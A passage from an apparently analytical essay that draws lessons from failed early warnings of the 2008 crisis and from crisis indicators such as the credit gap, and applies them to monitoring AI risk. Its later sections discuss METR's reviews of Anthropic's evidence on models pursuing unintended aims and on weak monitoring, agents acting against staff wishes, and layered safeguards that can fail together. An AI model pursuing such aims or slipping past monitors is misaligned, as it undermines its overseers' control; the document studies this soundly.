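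The Fed had even given up some relevant data. In March 2006 it stopped publishing M3, a broad measure of money that included some repos, because it judged that M3 added little information about the economy beyond narrower measures. That may have been right for forecasting GDP in normal times. M3 would not have shown haircuts or who was lending to whom, so keeping it would hardly have been enough to predict the crisis.

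Nobody had a full account of the mortgage losses either. Banks had pooled the loans, cut the pools into securities with different levels of risk, and sold them around the world. In August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value some of their American assets. A regulator could estimate the total losses from default rates and house prices, but could not tell who would bear them.

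### Why didn't thousands of series help?

Economists often condense many series into a few "factors", which capture what the series have in common. The Chicago Fed's National Activity Index, for example, turns 85 monthly series into a single number. A simple version of the method assumes that

xᵢₜ = λᵢfₜ + eᵢₜ

where xᵢ is one of the recorded series, f is the common factor, λᵢ is how strongly the series responds to it, and e is whatever is peculiar to that series. If every λ is 1 and the e's are independent and equally variable, averaging 100 series cuts the noise to a tenth of that in a single series. The method is therefore very good at measuring general economic activity.

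Now let z be something nobody records, such as how much of the financial system depends on overnight loans. For any set of weights w,

Cov(Σwᵢxᵢ, z) = Σwᵢ Cov(xᵢ, z)

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to move together. If z is unrelated to every recorded series, each term on the right is zero, so no weighting of the series can reveal it. Adding a thousand more series on factories and shops would not help if they were also unrelated to z. Fragile funding had some relation to the rest of the economy, since it helped pay for the housing boom. But it did little visible harm to jobs or output until lenders withdrew, when it was too late for an early warning.

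Condensing data can also hide a recorded warning. If one of 100 standardized series jumps by five standard deviations and the others do not move, the simple average of all 100 rises by only 0.05.

The choice of data series matters more than the number. In *The Real Effects of the Financial Crisis* (2018), Bernanke built factors from daily financial data, including measures of short-term funding costs. He found that the factors for funding and non-mortgage credit predicted the economy's decline better than those for housing or bank health. Most of the data were available in 2007. But Bernanke chose them ten years later, knowing where the panic had occurred, and the factors track the run on funding much better than the build-up of risk before it.

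### Good data, wrong framework

The New York Fed's economists had studied the housing boom before it ended and found no convincing evidence that houses were overvalued. Potter thinks they should have acted on much less than convincing evidence. They also assumed that financial markets are efficient, so the rapid growth of new kinds of mortgage finance worried them less. From mid-2007 they understood that a financial crisis was possible, but they did not fully connect it to jobs and output until 2008. The failures Potter lists have more to do with analysis than with missing data, and he considers complacency after so many stable years the biggest.

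*Seeing Like the Fed* (Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz, 2017) looked for the same problem in the transcripts of the FOMC, the Fed's rate-setting committee. The three sociologists combined close reading with topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Committee members discussed foreclosures, mortgage securities and strains in financial markets, but they interpreted these through macroeconomic theory, which treated housing as one sector of the economy and mostly left finance in the background. They had trouble putting the facts together to see that foreclosures damaged the securities, which in turn threatened the firms that had borrowed against them. They also tended to explain away unwelcome facts or treat them as normal. The working paper behind the article, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014), found surprisingly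 little recognition of a serious financial crisis as late as December 2007.

Transcripts are good evidence of how people reasoned, but they can't show what a committee with different training would have done. The FOMC's members also lacked some of the data that would have connected the facts they had. Still, as a newspaper article quoted by Better Markets points out, bad data cannot explain why the Fed discounted good data, which supports the sociologists' view.

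Public documents suggest that Fed economists paid little attention to earlier warnings. A VoxEU column reports that only 12 of 14,253 Fed documents from 1998 to 2008 mentioned Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose near-collapse in 1998 had threatened many of its lenders. Economists could have discussed the risk without naming the fund, and internal papers may have said more.

### Groupthink at the IMF

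The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors its member countries' economies and is supposed to warn them of dangers. In *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), the IMF's internal watchdog, the Independent Evaluation Office, used documents and interviews to examine what the IMF had told its members between 2004 and 2007. As late as April 2007, the IMF expected world growth to stay strong and thought that risks had declined.

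The evaluators rejected missing data as a core reason for the failure. IMF staff had figures on credit growth, borrowing and risky mortgages, and either ignored or misread them. They had less data on some emerging economies and still warned those countries. They also praised the American and British financial systems despite the missing data. In April 2008, with no extra access to data, they estimated that financial losses could reach $1 trillion, which some senior officials called alarmist. In 2009, with hindsight, the staff built a set of indicators for rich countries that would have flagged the United States, Britain and Iceland on 2006 data.

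Iceland is probably the clearest example of misreading the data. Its banks' assets grew from about 100% of GDP in 2003 to almost 1,000%. The IMF's 2007 report on Iceland noted the banks' size but concentrated on the risk of an overheating economy. IMF staff also held up high bank profits in other countries as a standard for Germany to meet. A senior official later told the evaluators that profits at American and British banks had been one of the main warning signs the IMF missed. In 2006 the IMF was reassured by historically low default rates on American mortgages, but rising house prices had helped keep defaults low, because owners who couldn't pay could sell or borrow more.

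The evaluators use "groupthink" to mean the tendency of a close-knit group of similar people to consider problems only within shared assumptions. Most IMF staff were macroeconomists who believed that markets would discipline large banks and that rich countries were unlikely to have financial crises. The IMF's chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, challenged this view in an August 2005 speech, warning that financial innovation could make the system more fragile and that a loss of confidence could freeze lending between banks. The speech did not influence the IMF's later work programme. Staff gave the evaluators different explanations, including that colleagues thought the event he described was improbable and that some resented his taking the lead on finance. Several senior staff said that strongly contrary views could "ruin one's career".

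Rajan's warning was easier for the evaluators to pick out than it was at the time, because they knew a crisis had followed. The IMF warned loudly in those years of a collapse of the dollar, but in the crisis investors bought dollars for safety.

### When the facts are in someone else's files

The insurer AIG had sold protection against losses on mortgage securities to many large banks. Each bank knew its own contracts, and AIG knew all of them, but the Fed did not supervise AIG. In September 2008, the day after Lehman filed for bankruptcy, the Fed agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion because it feared what the insurer's failure would do to everyone else. Someone with the authority to request the contracts could have seen this exposure by adding them up.

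The IMF lacked that authority over rich members. Between 2004 and 2007 it repeatedly asked to assess the US financial system, and the US government declined. IMF staff also deferred to American and British officials because those officials had confidential data on individual banks. The evaluators suspect that a US assessment might still have been too optimistic, since the IMF's assessments of several other rich countries were.

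Information can also get stuck inside an organisation. The IMF's twice-yearly financial stability report described many of the risks that later materialised, but almost half of the country economists in one survey said they seldom or never used it. Departments commented on each other's drafts so late that authors changed little. In their reply, IMF staff (2011) pointed to new work on links between finance and the wider economy and on how trouble spreads between countries. Silos were a harder problem, and *Recurring Issues from a decade of evaluation* (2014), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, reported them again.

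### Britain's shrinking Labour Force Survey

Data can also become less reliable while the published series keeps its name and format. Britain's unemployment rate comes from the Labour Force Survey, in which the Office for National Statistics (ONS) interviews a sample of households. Close to half of the households it approached took part in the early 2010s, but only about 17% did by the third quarter of 2023. That October the ONS suspended its main estimates from the survey and used tax and benefit records instead until February 2024.

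If the ONS approaches the same number of households, a fall in the response rate from 50% to 17% makes random errors about 70% larger. A bigger sample can fix that. The worse problem is that people who answer may differ from people who don't:

measured rate − true rate = (1 − r)(R − N)

Here r is the response rate, R is the rate among people who respond and N is the rate among those who do not. Suppose 75% of respondents and 77% of non-respondents have a job. The survey then understates the employment rate by 1 percentage point if the response rate is 50%, and by about 1.7 points if it is 17%. Doubling the number of households approached would not change this error.

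Statisticians can reduce the bias by giving more weight to groups that respond less, but only for characteristics they know about. In November 2024 the Resolution Foundation, a think tank, used payroll and population data to estimate that the survey had missed about 930,000 of the jobs added since 2019. An error of that size matters to the Bank of England because spare capacity is a central input to its inflation forecast. Unlike the missing repo data, this weakness was visible. The Bank could see the response rate falling and knew the figures were unreliable, but it could not work out the correct figures from that alone.

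### Did governments close the gaps after 2008?

In 2009 the IMF and the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial regulators from major economies, gave the G20 governments 20 recommendations for better data. The resulting Data Gaps Initiative is now in its third phase. Regulators have published yearly figures on lending outside banks since 2011. The largest international banks report their exposures to major counterparties to a confidential hub at the Bank for International Settlements, which shares them with participating supervisors. A related G20 project gives firms that trade in financial markets a 20-character identifier, so regulators can tell whether two contracts involve the same company.

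These are real improvements, especially for data split among several countries, but they took a long time. US officials did not adopt a rule for collecting daily data on one large part of the repo market until May 2024. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in March 2021, its banks lost more than $10 billion. Archegos had made similar bets through several of them, and none could see its positions with the others. The third phase, which began in 2022, includes work on gaining access to private data.

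It is hard to say whether better data have prevented a crisis, because nobody can observe the crises that did not happen. The programme was also a response to the last crisis. It gives governments much more data on repos and mortgage securities, but somebody has to notice the next unmeasured danger before governments can ask firms to report data on it.

### AI has many test scores and few figures on use

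Hundreds of AI benchmark results are public, but it is much harder to find out how much of a company's research AI is doing, what systems its agents can reach, or how often those agents do something staff did not want. Some developers publish such figures, but each chooses its own definitions, and no statistical office collects them from every developer. Averaging more benchmarks into a capability index won't fill this gap, for the same reason that more factory data could not reveal fragile funding.

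METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. It was a pilot covering one month.

Asking staff is a poor substitute for measurement. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it concluded that a survey of the company's staff on their use of AI provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people are bad at judging how AI affects their work. In a trial in early 2025, for example, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people may still misjudge their effects.

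### What does a score of 97% mean?

The scores that do exist are easy to misread. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of answering each question on a test correctly, and its errors are random. It will score about 97% on a single try. Given five tries at each question, it will get nearly all of them right at least once, which shows the best it can do. It will get only about 86% of them right all five times, which is closer to the level it reaches reliably.

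If the model instead fails on the same 3% of questions every time, its ceiling and its floor are both 97%. The single-try score is the same in either case, so a monitor has to repeat the questions to find out how reliable the model is.

Whether a model's best or worst performance matters depends on the danger. An attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success. If a model completes a harmful task 10% of the time and the tries are independent, 20 tries give an 88% chance of at least one success, so a monitor who reads 10% as "usually fails" misjudges the risk. A safeguard has to work every time, and a model that refuses a dangerous request 97% of the time has a 78% chance of complying at least once in 50 independent tries. People misread high bank profits before 2008 in the same way, taking a number that measured one thing as evidence of another.

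Test scores also become less informative over time, much as the Labour Force Survey did. Under a standard model of testing, the information that a question provides about a model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a right answer. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.02 when p is 98%. A test on which models score 98% therefore needs about 13 times as many questions to measure ability as precisely as one on which they score 50%. Most of the questions no longer help to tell strong models apart, even though none have been withdrawn.

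### What METR saw at Anthropic

AI companies hold much of the best evidence on AI progress. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which contributed to the shorter forecasts described in the previous section, is the most detailed attempt so far to examine that evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

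Scores on Anthropic's own index of capabilities have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable choices in the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the case for a lasting acceleration depends heavily on unreleased models. He writes that a sceptic looking only at public models could argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace. The internal models make that much harder to argue.

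METR had better evidence than the index, but it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative, citing the risk of helping other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of what it could and could not discuss. Outsiders therefore know that stronger evidence exists but can't check how METR interpreted it. This matters because METR thought much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

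According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's public risk report in August described AI as speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording was defensible as a best guess, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how uncertain it was. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

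The reviewers in an earlier case had much less access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the internal version of the August report. They examined the claim that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, but they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

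In both cases the private evidence was more worrying than the public version. Two reviews of one company are too few to establish a pattern, and Anthropic allowed more scrutiny than it was obliged to. But an outsider who assumes that undisclosed evidence is reassuring would make much the same mistake as the IMF staff who trusted American regulators because those regulators had better data.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. She thinks the science is too young for an auditor just to verify a company's claims, since companies do not yet make claims in a structured, standardised form that can be verified. The counterparty data in Basel suggests that some of the evidence could stay confidential and still be useful. That arrangement works because banks report the same quantities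 in the same form, and supervisors can require them to do so. METR depended on an invitation, and it could not compare Anthropic with a competitor because the quantities it examined have no agreed definitions.

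## How are early-warning indicators for rare events built and tested?

Even with complete and honest figures, somebody has to decide how high a figure must go before it counts as an alarm and how many false alarms to accept. Economists have worked on both problems since the 1990s, when currency crises hit Mexico and then much of Asia. They can test their answers on dozens of past crises, whereas people monitoring AI risk have few or no catastrophes to test theirs on.

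### The signals approach

In a currency crisis, investors sell a country's money so heavily that it loses much of its value, or the central bank spends much of its foreign reserves defending it. *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) proposed a warning system that much later work builds on.

Researchers who built early-warning indicators for currency crises started by defining a crisis. *Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (Berg and Pattillo 1999) describes a definition based on an index that combines each month's percentage fall in the currency with the percentage fall in reserves, weighted so that both parts vary equally. A month counts as a crisis if the index is more than three standard deviations above its average. Without reserves, the definition would leave out attacks that a central bank fought off at great expense.

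They then chose a warning window of 24 months, so a signal counts as correct if a crisis follows within two years. A longer window makes it easier for a signal to count as correct, but it makes the warning vaguer and means researchers must wait longer to score signals. In April 1997, just before Thailand's crisis, a researcher could score only signals from April 1995 or earlier, because the two years had not yet passed for later ones.

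The system has 15 monthly indicators, including exports, share prices and the ratio of domestic credit to GDP. Each one gives a signal when it passes a threshold, which is set as a percentile of the country's own history. If the threshold for credit growth is the 80th percentile, the indicator signals in the 20% of months when credit grew fastest. The same percentile applies to every country, but it might correspond to 10% growth in a stable country and 40% in a volatile one.

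Every month then belongs in one of four cells.

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A (hit) | B (false alarm) |
| No signal | C (miss) | D (correctly quiet) |

The noise-to-signal ratio compares how often the indicator signals in calm months with how often it signals before a crisis:

N = [B / (B + D)] / [A / (A + C)]

An indicator with a ratio of 1 is no better than chance, and a lower ratio is better. For each indicator, Kaminsky and her co-authors chose the percentile that gave the lowest ratio. When Berg and Pattillo repeated the exercise for 23 countries, the best indicator, with a ratio of 0.25, was the real exchange rate (the currency's value adjusted for prices at home and abroad) relative to its trend. Seven of the 15 indicators had ratios above 1.

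Kaminsky later combined the indicators into one index by adding up the active signals, each weighted by the inverse of its indicator's ratio. A signal from the real exchange rate therefore counts four times as much as one from an indicator with a ratio of 1. To turn the index into a probability, she looked at how often a crisis had followed each value in the past.

The rankings may be less stable than they look. Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky (2000) found in *Early Warning System* that the rankings hardly changed when the sample grew from 20 countries to 25. But share prices rank second in that study for currency crises, with a ratio of 0.46, whereas Berg and Pattillo got 1.59 from a different sample, which would make share prices worse than no indicator. Adding five countries to a sample is a much weaker test than using a different sample.

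### Would it have predicted the Asian crisis?

Berg and Pattillo of the IMF asked how well a forecaster using the system in late 1996 would have done. They fitted it to data up to April 1995 and tested it on data from May 1995 to the end of 1997. The table gives their results for two definitions of an alarm, with noise-to-signal ratios calculated from their counts.

| Crisis probability that sets off an alarm | Alarms | Alarms followed by a crisis | Pre-crisis months with an alarm | Noise-to-signal ratio |
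|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 25% | 83 | 37% | 25% | 0.61 |
| Above 50% | 6 | 83% | 4% | 0.07 |

At the 25% cut-off, the system missed most of the pre-crisis months, and most of its alarms were false. It still did better than guessing, since a crisis followed 37% of months with an alarm and 24% of months without one. Berg and Pattillo also tested two rival models, and neither gave useful forecasts. *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, by Edison at the Fed, found that an extended version of the system anticipated some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 but had several weaknesses.

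The table also shows a problem with the noise-to-signal ratio. By that measure the 50% cut-off is more than eight times as good, although it missed 96% of the pre-crisis months. An indicator that signalled only once in 30 years, and happened to be right, would have a perfect ratio of zero. In *Early warning indicators of banking crises* (2018), economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, therefore choose the threshold with the lowest ratio among those that catch at least two-thirds of crises.

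### Why are most alarms false?

Suppose crises occur in 4% of years, and an indicator catches 80% of them but also gives false alarms in 20% of calm years. Its noise-to-signal ratio is 0.20/0.80, or 0.25, which matches the best indicator in Berg and Pattillo's sample. Here are the expected results for 50 countries over 20 years.

| | Crisis | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 32 | 192 | 224 |
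| No alarm | 8 | 768 | 776 |

Only 32 of the 224 alarms, about 14%, come before a crisis. Calm years are so much more common than crises that a fifth of them produce far more alarms than four-fifths of the crises do. In general,

odds of a crisis after an alarm = odds before the alarm / N

Before an alarm, the odds of a crisis are 1 to 24. The indicator's false alarm rate is a quarter of the rate at which it catches crises, so an alarm raises the odds to 1 to 6, a probability of one in seven. For half of the alarms to be right, the ratio of false alarm rate to catch rate would have to be about 0.04, so an indicator that catches 80% of crises could give a false alarm in only about 3% of calm years.

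Reinhart and her co-authors examined 87 currency crises and 29 banking crises. When the real exchange rate signalled, a currency crisis followed 62% of the time but a banking crisis only 24% of the time. Most of this gap exists because banking crises were rarer. The indicator was also somewhat worse at predicting them, with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.35 instead of 0.22, but even with a ratio of 0.22, only about a third of its signals would have come before a banking crisis.

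The BIS economists caution readers against confusing the share of crises that had a warning with the share of warnings that led to a crisis. Their rule of thumb is that a crisis follows a breached threshold about half the time, though they warn that this figure depends heavily on the sample. It is much higher than 14% partly because they allow three years for the crisis to arrive. If each year independently has a 4% chance of a crisis, about 11.5% of three-year periods contain one, and an indicator with a ratio of 0.25 would then be right about 34% of the time.

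A mostly false alarm can still be worth acting on. Let F be the cost of reacting to a false alarm, and M the extra cost of a crisis that nobody prepared for, compared with one that the authorities did prepare for. Reacting to all 224 alarms wastes 192F and saves 32M, so it pays only if M is more than six times F. Precautions that work badly raise the bar. If they prevent only half the damage, a crisis has to do more than 14 times as much damage as the precautions cost. (The figure is 14 instead of 12 because the authorities also pay for the precautions when the alarm is right.)

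### The credit gap

The best-known indicator for banking crises is the credit gap, which is the difference between the ratio of credit to GDP and its long-run trend. Credit here means the total debt of households and non-financial firms. The idea is that lending that has grown much faster than the economy for several years probably includes many bad loans. Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe first showed in 2002 that the gap was useful for predicting crises, according to *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* (Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, 2014).

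To find the trend, economists choose the values μ that minimise

Σ(cₜ − μₜ)² + λ Σ[(μₜ₊₁ − μₜ) − (μₜ − μₜ₋₁)]²

where c is the credit ratio. The first sum keeps the trend close to the data, and the second penalises bends in it. A large λ therefore gives a stiff trend. Economists studying ordinary business cycles set λ to 1,600 for quarterly data. The BIS uses 400,000, on the view that credit cycles last about four times as long. It calculates the trend for each date from earlier data only, as a policymaker would have had to do at the time.

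One way to judge an early-warning indicator is to plot its hit rate against its false alarm rate at every possible threshold. Engineers developed this plot, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, for radar in the Second World War. A very high threshold gives no hits and no false alarms, and lowering it adds some of both. The two rates rise equally for a useless indicator, which produces a diagonal line, while a good indicator reaches a high hit rate when its false alarm rate is still low.

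Britain's curve is easy to follow because the data include only two British crises, which started in 1991 and 2007. With a threshold of 9 percentage points, the credit gap warned of both but also gave some false alarms. A threshold above 11.5 misses the 2007 crisis, while one below 9 only adds false alarms. With two crises, the hit rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so the BIS has to set one threshold for all countries together.

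The area under the curve sums up an indicator's performance in one number. It is the chance that a randomly chosen pre-crisis quarter has a higher reading than a randomly chosen calm one, so 0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect. The measure is popular because nobody knows how much harm misses and false alarms do. But it also counts performance at thresholds nobody would use.

By this measure, Drehmann and Juselius's *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013) found that two indicators consistently beat the others. The credit gap did better from five to two years before a crisis, and the debt service ratio (the share of income spent on interest and repayments) did better closer to the crisis. House prices are harder to use alone because they usually slow or fall in the last year before a crisis, so the warning tends to stop just as the danger becomes acute.

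### From an indicator to a bank rule

After 2008, international regulators included the credit gap in the Basel III rules on bank capital, the shareholder money that absorbs a bank's losses. Under the standard formula, banks need no extra capital if the gap is below 2 percentage points. The requirement then rises in a straight line to 2.5% of their risk-weighted assets at a gap of 10. Regulators can release the extra capital when losses arrive, but Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis found that credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay, are a better guide than the gap for that decision.

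Requiring banks to hold extra capital is fairly cheap, so false alarms are tolerable. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis cite estimates that each extra point of required capital lowers GDP by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. The full 2.5-point increase would cost 0.25% to 0.5% of GDP. If only one alarm in seven is right, the extra capital has to prevent losses of roughly 1.8% to 3.5% of GDP in a crisis to pay for itself, which is plausible for a serious crisis. The same indicator would not be accurate enough to justify a measure that cost ten times as much.

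Basel III requires regulators to consider the gap and explain their decisions, but they don't have to follow the formula. By 2014 the Bank of England was watching 18 indicators, including the gap. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis defend this discretion because no indicator is infallible and combinations do better than any single one. But discretion also lets regulators explain away an unwelcome alarm. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis accept that a country can have good reasons to disregard the gap, but think such cases should be exceptions and need careful analysis.

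### Did the indicators explain 2008?

Rose and Spiegel tested whether conditions in 2006 and earlier explained how badly 107 countries suffered in 2008, in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis* (2009). They measured the damage by changes in GDP, share prices, credit ratings and exchange rates, and tried more than 60 possible causes, including house prices, bank regulation and foreign reserves. Most had no clear link to the damage. They concluded that early-warning systems, which must also predict when a crisis will happen, were unlikely to be accurate. In an update, *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis*, they again found few reliable indicators, although countries that exported more than they imported seemed to suffer less.

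One reply is that the study deliberately left out contagion. A country with modest domestic lending could still have suffered because its banks owned American mortgage securities or its factories sold to American customers. Its domestic indicators would then appear to have failed, though they measured domestic risks correctly.

The BIS economists avoid this problem by leaving out crises they consider imported from abroad, such as Switzerland's in 2008. That is reasonable for judging an indicator of domestic lending, but someone has to decide afterwards which crises were imported, and a finance minister cares about both kinds. The credit gap's critics and defenders are therefore partly describing different events. It may be a decent warning that a country's own banks are becoming fragile but a poor guide to which countries will suffer in a global panic.

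Borio and Lowe proposed the gap before 2008, so its success in that crisis was not just the result of fitting old data. But this is close to a single success. The BIS had only 30 crises for its best-covered indicator, and 12 of the 19 crises for which it could compare all its indicators were part of the same global crisis.

Later alarms provide a small additional test. In June 2017 both the credit gap and the debt service ratio were above their thresholds in Canada, China and Hong Kong. None of the three had a systemic banking crisis in the next three years, so by the formal rules these were false alarms. Chinese property developers began to fail in 2021, after that window had closed. The BIS economists note that the gap often signals five to seven years early, but if an alarm can count as early for that long, few alarms will be judged false.

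### Can anyone measure the gap in time?

Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) made a different objection in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*. They collected 63 versions of the US data, each as it stood at the time, and compared the credit gap a regulator would have calculated then with the gap calculated years later from the full data. The revisions were about as large as the gap itself.

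The gap changed mainly because the trend was re-estimated as new data arrived, and corrections to the existing data explained little of the change. Suppose credit has been near 150% of GDP for years and then climbs to 160%. With data only up to that point, the method might put the trend at 152% and the gap at 8 points. If credit keeps climbing for another five years, the method treats more of the earlier climb as trend, and might revise its estimate for the earlier date to 157%, leaving a gap of 3 points. In late 2001 and again in 2003, the gap measured at the time would have led regulators to require extra capital from US banks, but the revised gap would not have. Edge and Meisenzahl estimate that this requirement could have wrongly reduced lending by a large amount and slowed the recovery from the 2001 recession, though interest rates on loans would have risen only modestly.

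Drehmann and Tsatsaronis reply that regulators need the credit gap to predict crises, not to estimate the final trend accurately. They compared a gap calculated only from past data with one that also used later data, and the first predicted crises better, except at horizons of less than a year. This answers the claim that the gap is useless in real time, but it also makes the gap harder to interpret. If the supposedly more accurate version predicts worse, the gap's predictive value probably doesn't come from measuring how far credit has strayed from a sustainable level.

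*Mind the Basel Gap* (Lof and Jylhä, 2019) shows that the official credit-to-GDP gap is nearly the same as the change in that ratio over the previous four years. Regulators could therefore drop the elaborate trend and lose very little. This finding also explains why the gap can close during a long boom, since credit that keeps rising at the same fast pace soon looks normal when compared with its own recent past. The Dutch gap, for example, signalled danger from 1998 to 2004 but had stopped by the time the country's banking crisis came in 2008. Central Banking's *BIS economists test fixes for credit-to-GDP gap* reports that the proposed fixes also have problems.

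### What can stand in for an AI catastrophe?

An AI monitor can copy most of this procedure, including the definition of the event, the window and the threshold. But if there has never been a catastrophe, cells A and C are both zero, so the monitor can estimate how often an indicator gives false alarms but not how often it would catch a catastrophe. The lack of catastrophes is also weak evidence of safety. If 100 model releases pass without one, and each carried the same independent risk, that risk could still be as high as 3% per release at the usual 95% confidence level. Newer models are more capable than older ones, so 3% may not be an upper limit for the next release.

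The rarer the event, the larger the share of alarms that are false. If one model in a thousand would cause a catastrophe, an indicator with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.25 would be right about once in 250 alarms. Reacting to an alarm would be worthwhile only if a miss did about 250 times as much harm as a false alarm. That condition is easy to meet if the reaction is a week of extra testing and the harm is thousands of deaths, but harder to meet if the reaction is to withdraw a product that millions of people use.

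Monitors can instead test their indicators on related events that are more common than the catastrophe. The study by Reinhart and her co-authors gives an idea of how well this might work. If economists had used only records of currency crises to predict banking crises, they would have picked the right top two indicators, the real exchange rate and share prices. But they would have ranked the ratio of money to foreign reserves fourth instead of ninth, and bank deposits last instead of eighth. The correlation between the rankings for the two kinds of crisis is about 0.6. Testing on a related event is better than nothing, but currency and banking crises are probably more alike than a minor AI incident and a catastrophe.

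Near misses are the closest substitute for data on the rare event itself. Suppose a developer has three safeguards in sequence, each of which lets through one harmful attempt in ten. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 100 get past the first safeguard, ten get past the first two and one gets past all three. The nine attempts stopped only by the last safeguard are near misses, and they give the developer far more to learn from than the single disaster. This assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If the last two rely on the same AI model, an attempt that gets past one may get past both, and the developer will see few near misses before the disaster.

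Incidents have already caused some harm, so they show that a danger exists outside the laboratory. Incident counts are easy to misread because they depend on how many people use AI. If use triples and reported incidents double, the rate per user has fallen by a third while the total harm has grown. A change in reporting rules can produce the same figures. Common incidents may also have different causes from catastrophes, so reducing them may do little to prevent catastrophes.

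Another substitute is an intermediate capability, a skill that a model would need before it could do the harmful thing. Suppose a model must complete five steps to carry out an attack. If it succeeds at each step 60% of the time, it completes the whole attack about 8% of the time. At 80% per step the figure is 33%, and at 90% it is 59%. Scores on single steps therefore give warning while success at the whole task is still rare, but a threshold of 90% per step would give that warning much too late. The calculation also leaves out human help, and a user who can do the hardest step alone needs a model for only the other four.

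Controlled tests are the closest a monitor can get to real hits and misses. A developer might run an expensive trial in which volunteers attempt a harmless version of a dangerous task with and without a model's help, and use a cheaper automated test as the early warning. In a hypothetical example, 40 models go through both. Ten give substantial help in the trial, and the automated test had flagged nine of those ten and six of the other 30. The noise-to-signal ratio is 0.22, and 60% of the alarms were right. With only ten positive cases, though, the true hit rate could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. Any developer with enough paired results could do this calculation. It would show how well the automated test predicts the trial, but not how well the trial predicts harm.

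### How do AI proposals justify their thresholds?

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) borrows the term "key risk indicator" from other industries for a measurable proxy for risk. The developer first sets a risk tolerance, the level of risk it will accept, and then translates it into indicator values. Economists instead choose thresholds by testing them against past data. The BIS set its credit-gap threshold at 9 points because that value had caught enough past crises. An AI developer has no past catastrophes to test against, so it has to derive the threshold from a model of how harm would happen.

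An invented example shows how much depends on that model. Suppose a developer will accept a chance of 1 in 1,000 per year that somebody uses its AI to carry out a catastrophic attack. If 20 groups try each year, each attempt can have at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of success. If a group without AI succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, the AI can raise that rate fivefold before the risk exceeds the developer's tolerance. But nobody knows how many groups will try. The limit would be a factor of 50 with two groups, while with 200 the risk would exceed the tolerance even without AI.

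*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges that complete risk models are extremely difficult to build and recommends starting with a small number of scenarios. Developers mostly avoid the problem by setting thresholds for capability and treating capability as a stand-in for risk. The paper also recommends thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on a model. This requirement usefully rules out vague thresholds, but evaluators can still agree that a model has crossed a threshold that has little to do with harm. Their agreement is evidence that the measurement is repeatable, whereas the BIS could also check that its threshold was related to crises.

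Some AI developers have not set the thresholds needed to test their indicators. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies on whether they had set numerical thresholds for their key risk indicators, and gave one company 0%. That company's framework lists public benchmarks that could serve as early warnings, such as WMDP, which tests for hazardous knowledge, but sets no score on any of them that would count as a warning. The signals approach cannot be used to test these indicators, because without thresholds nobody can count their hits and false alarms.

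*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that existing frameworks cover what developers must do as models become more capable but barely address who should be able to use them. It proposes tiers of access and suggests assigning models to them using developers' existing thresholds and tests. It also cites an argument that capability alone is too narrow a basis for a safe limit, which should also take account of a model's behaviour, its effects on society, governance and ethics. Broader measures could detect dangers that a capability test misses, but each one needs its own threshold, and monitors have even less data for setting a threshold on social effects than on hacking skills. Reusing the existing thresholds takes less work, but any mistake in them would then affect decisions about access as well as safeguards.

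## How did the Bank of England change its forecasting?

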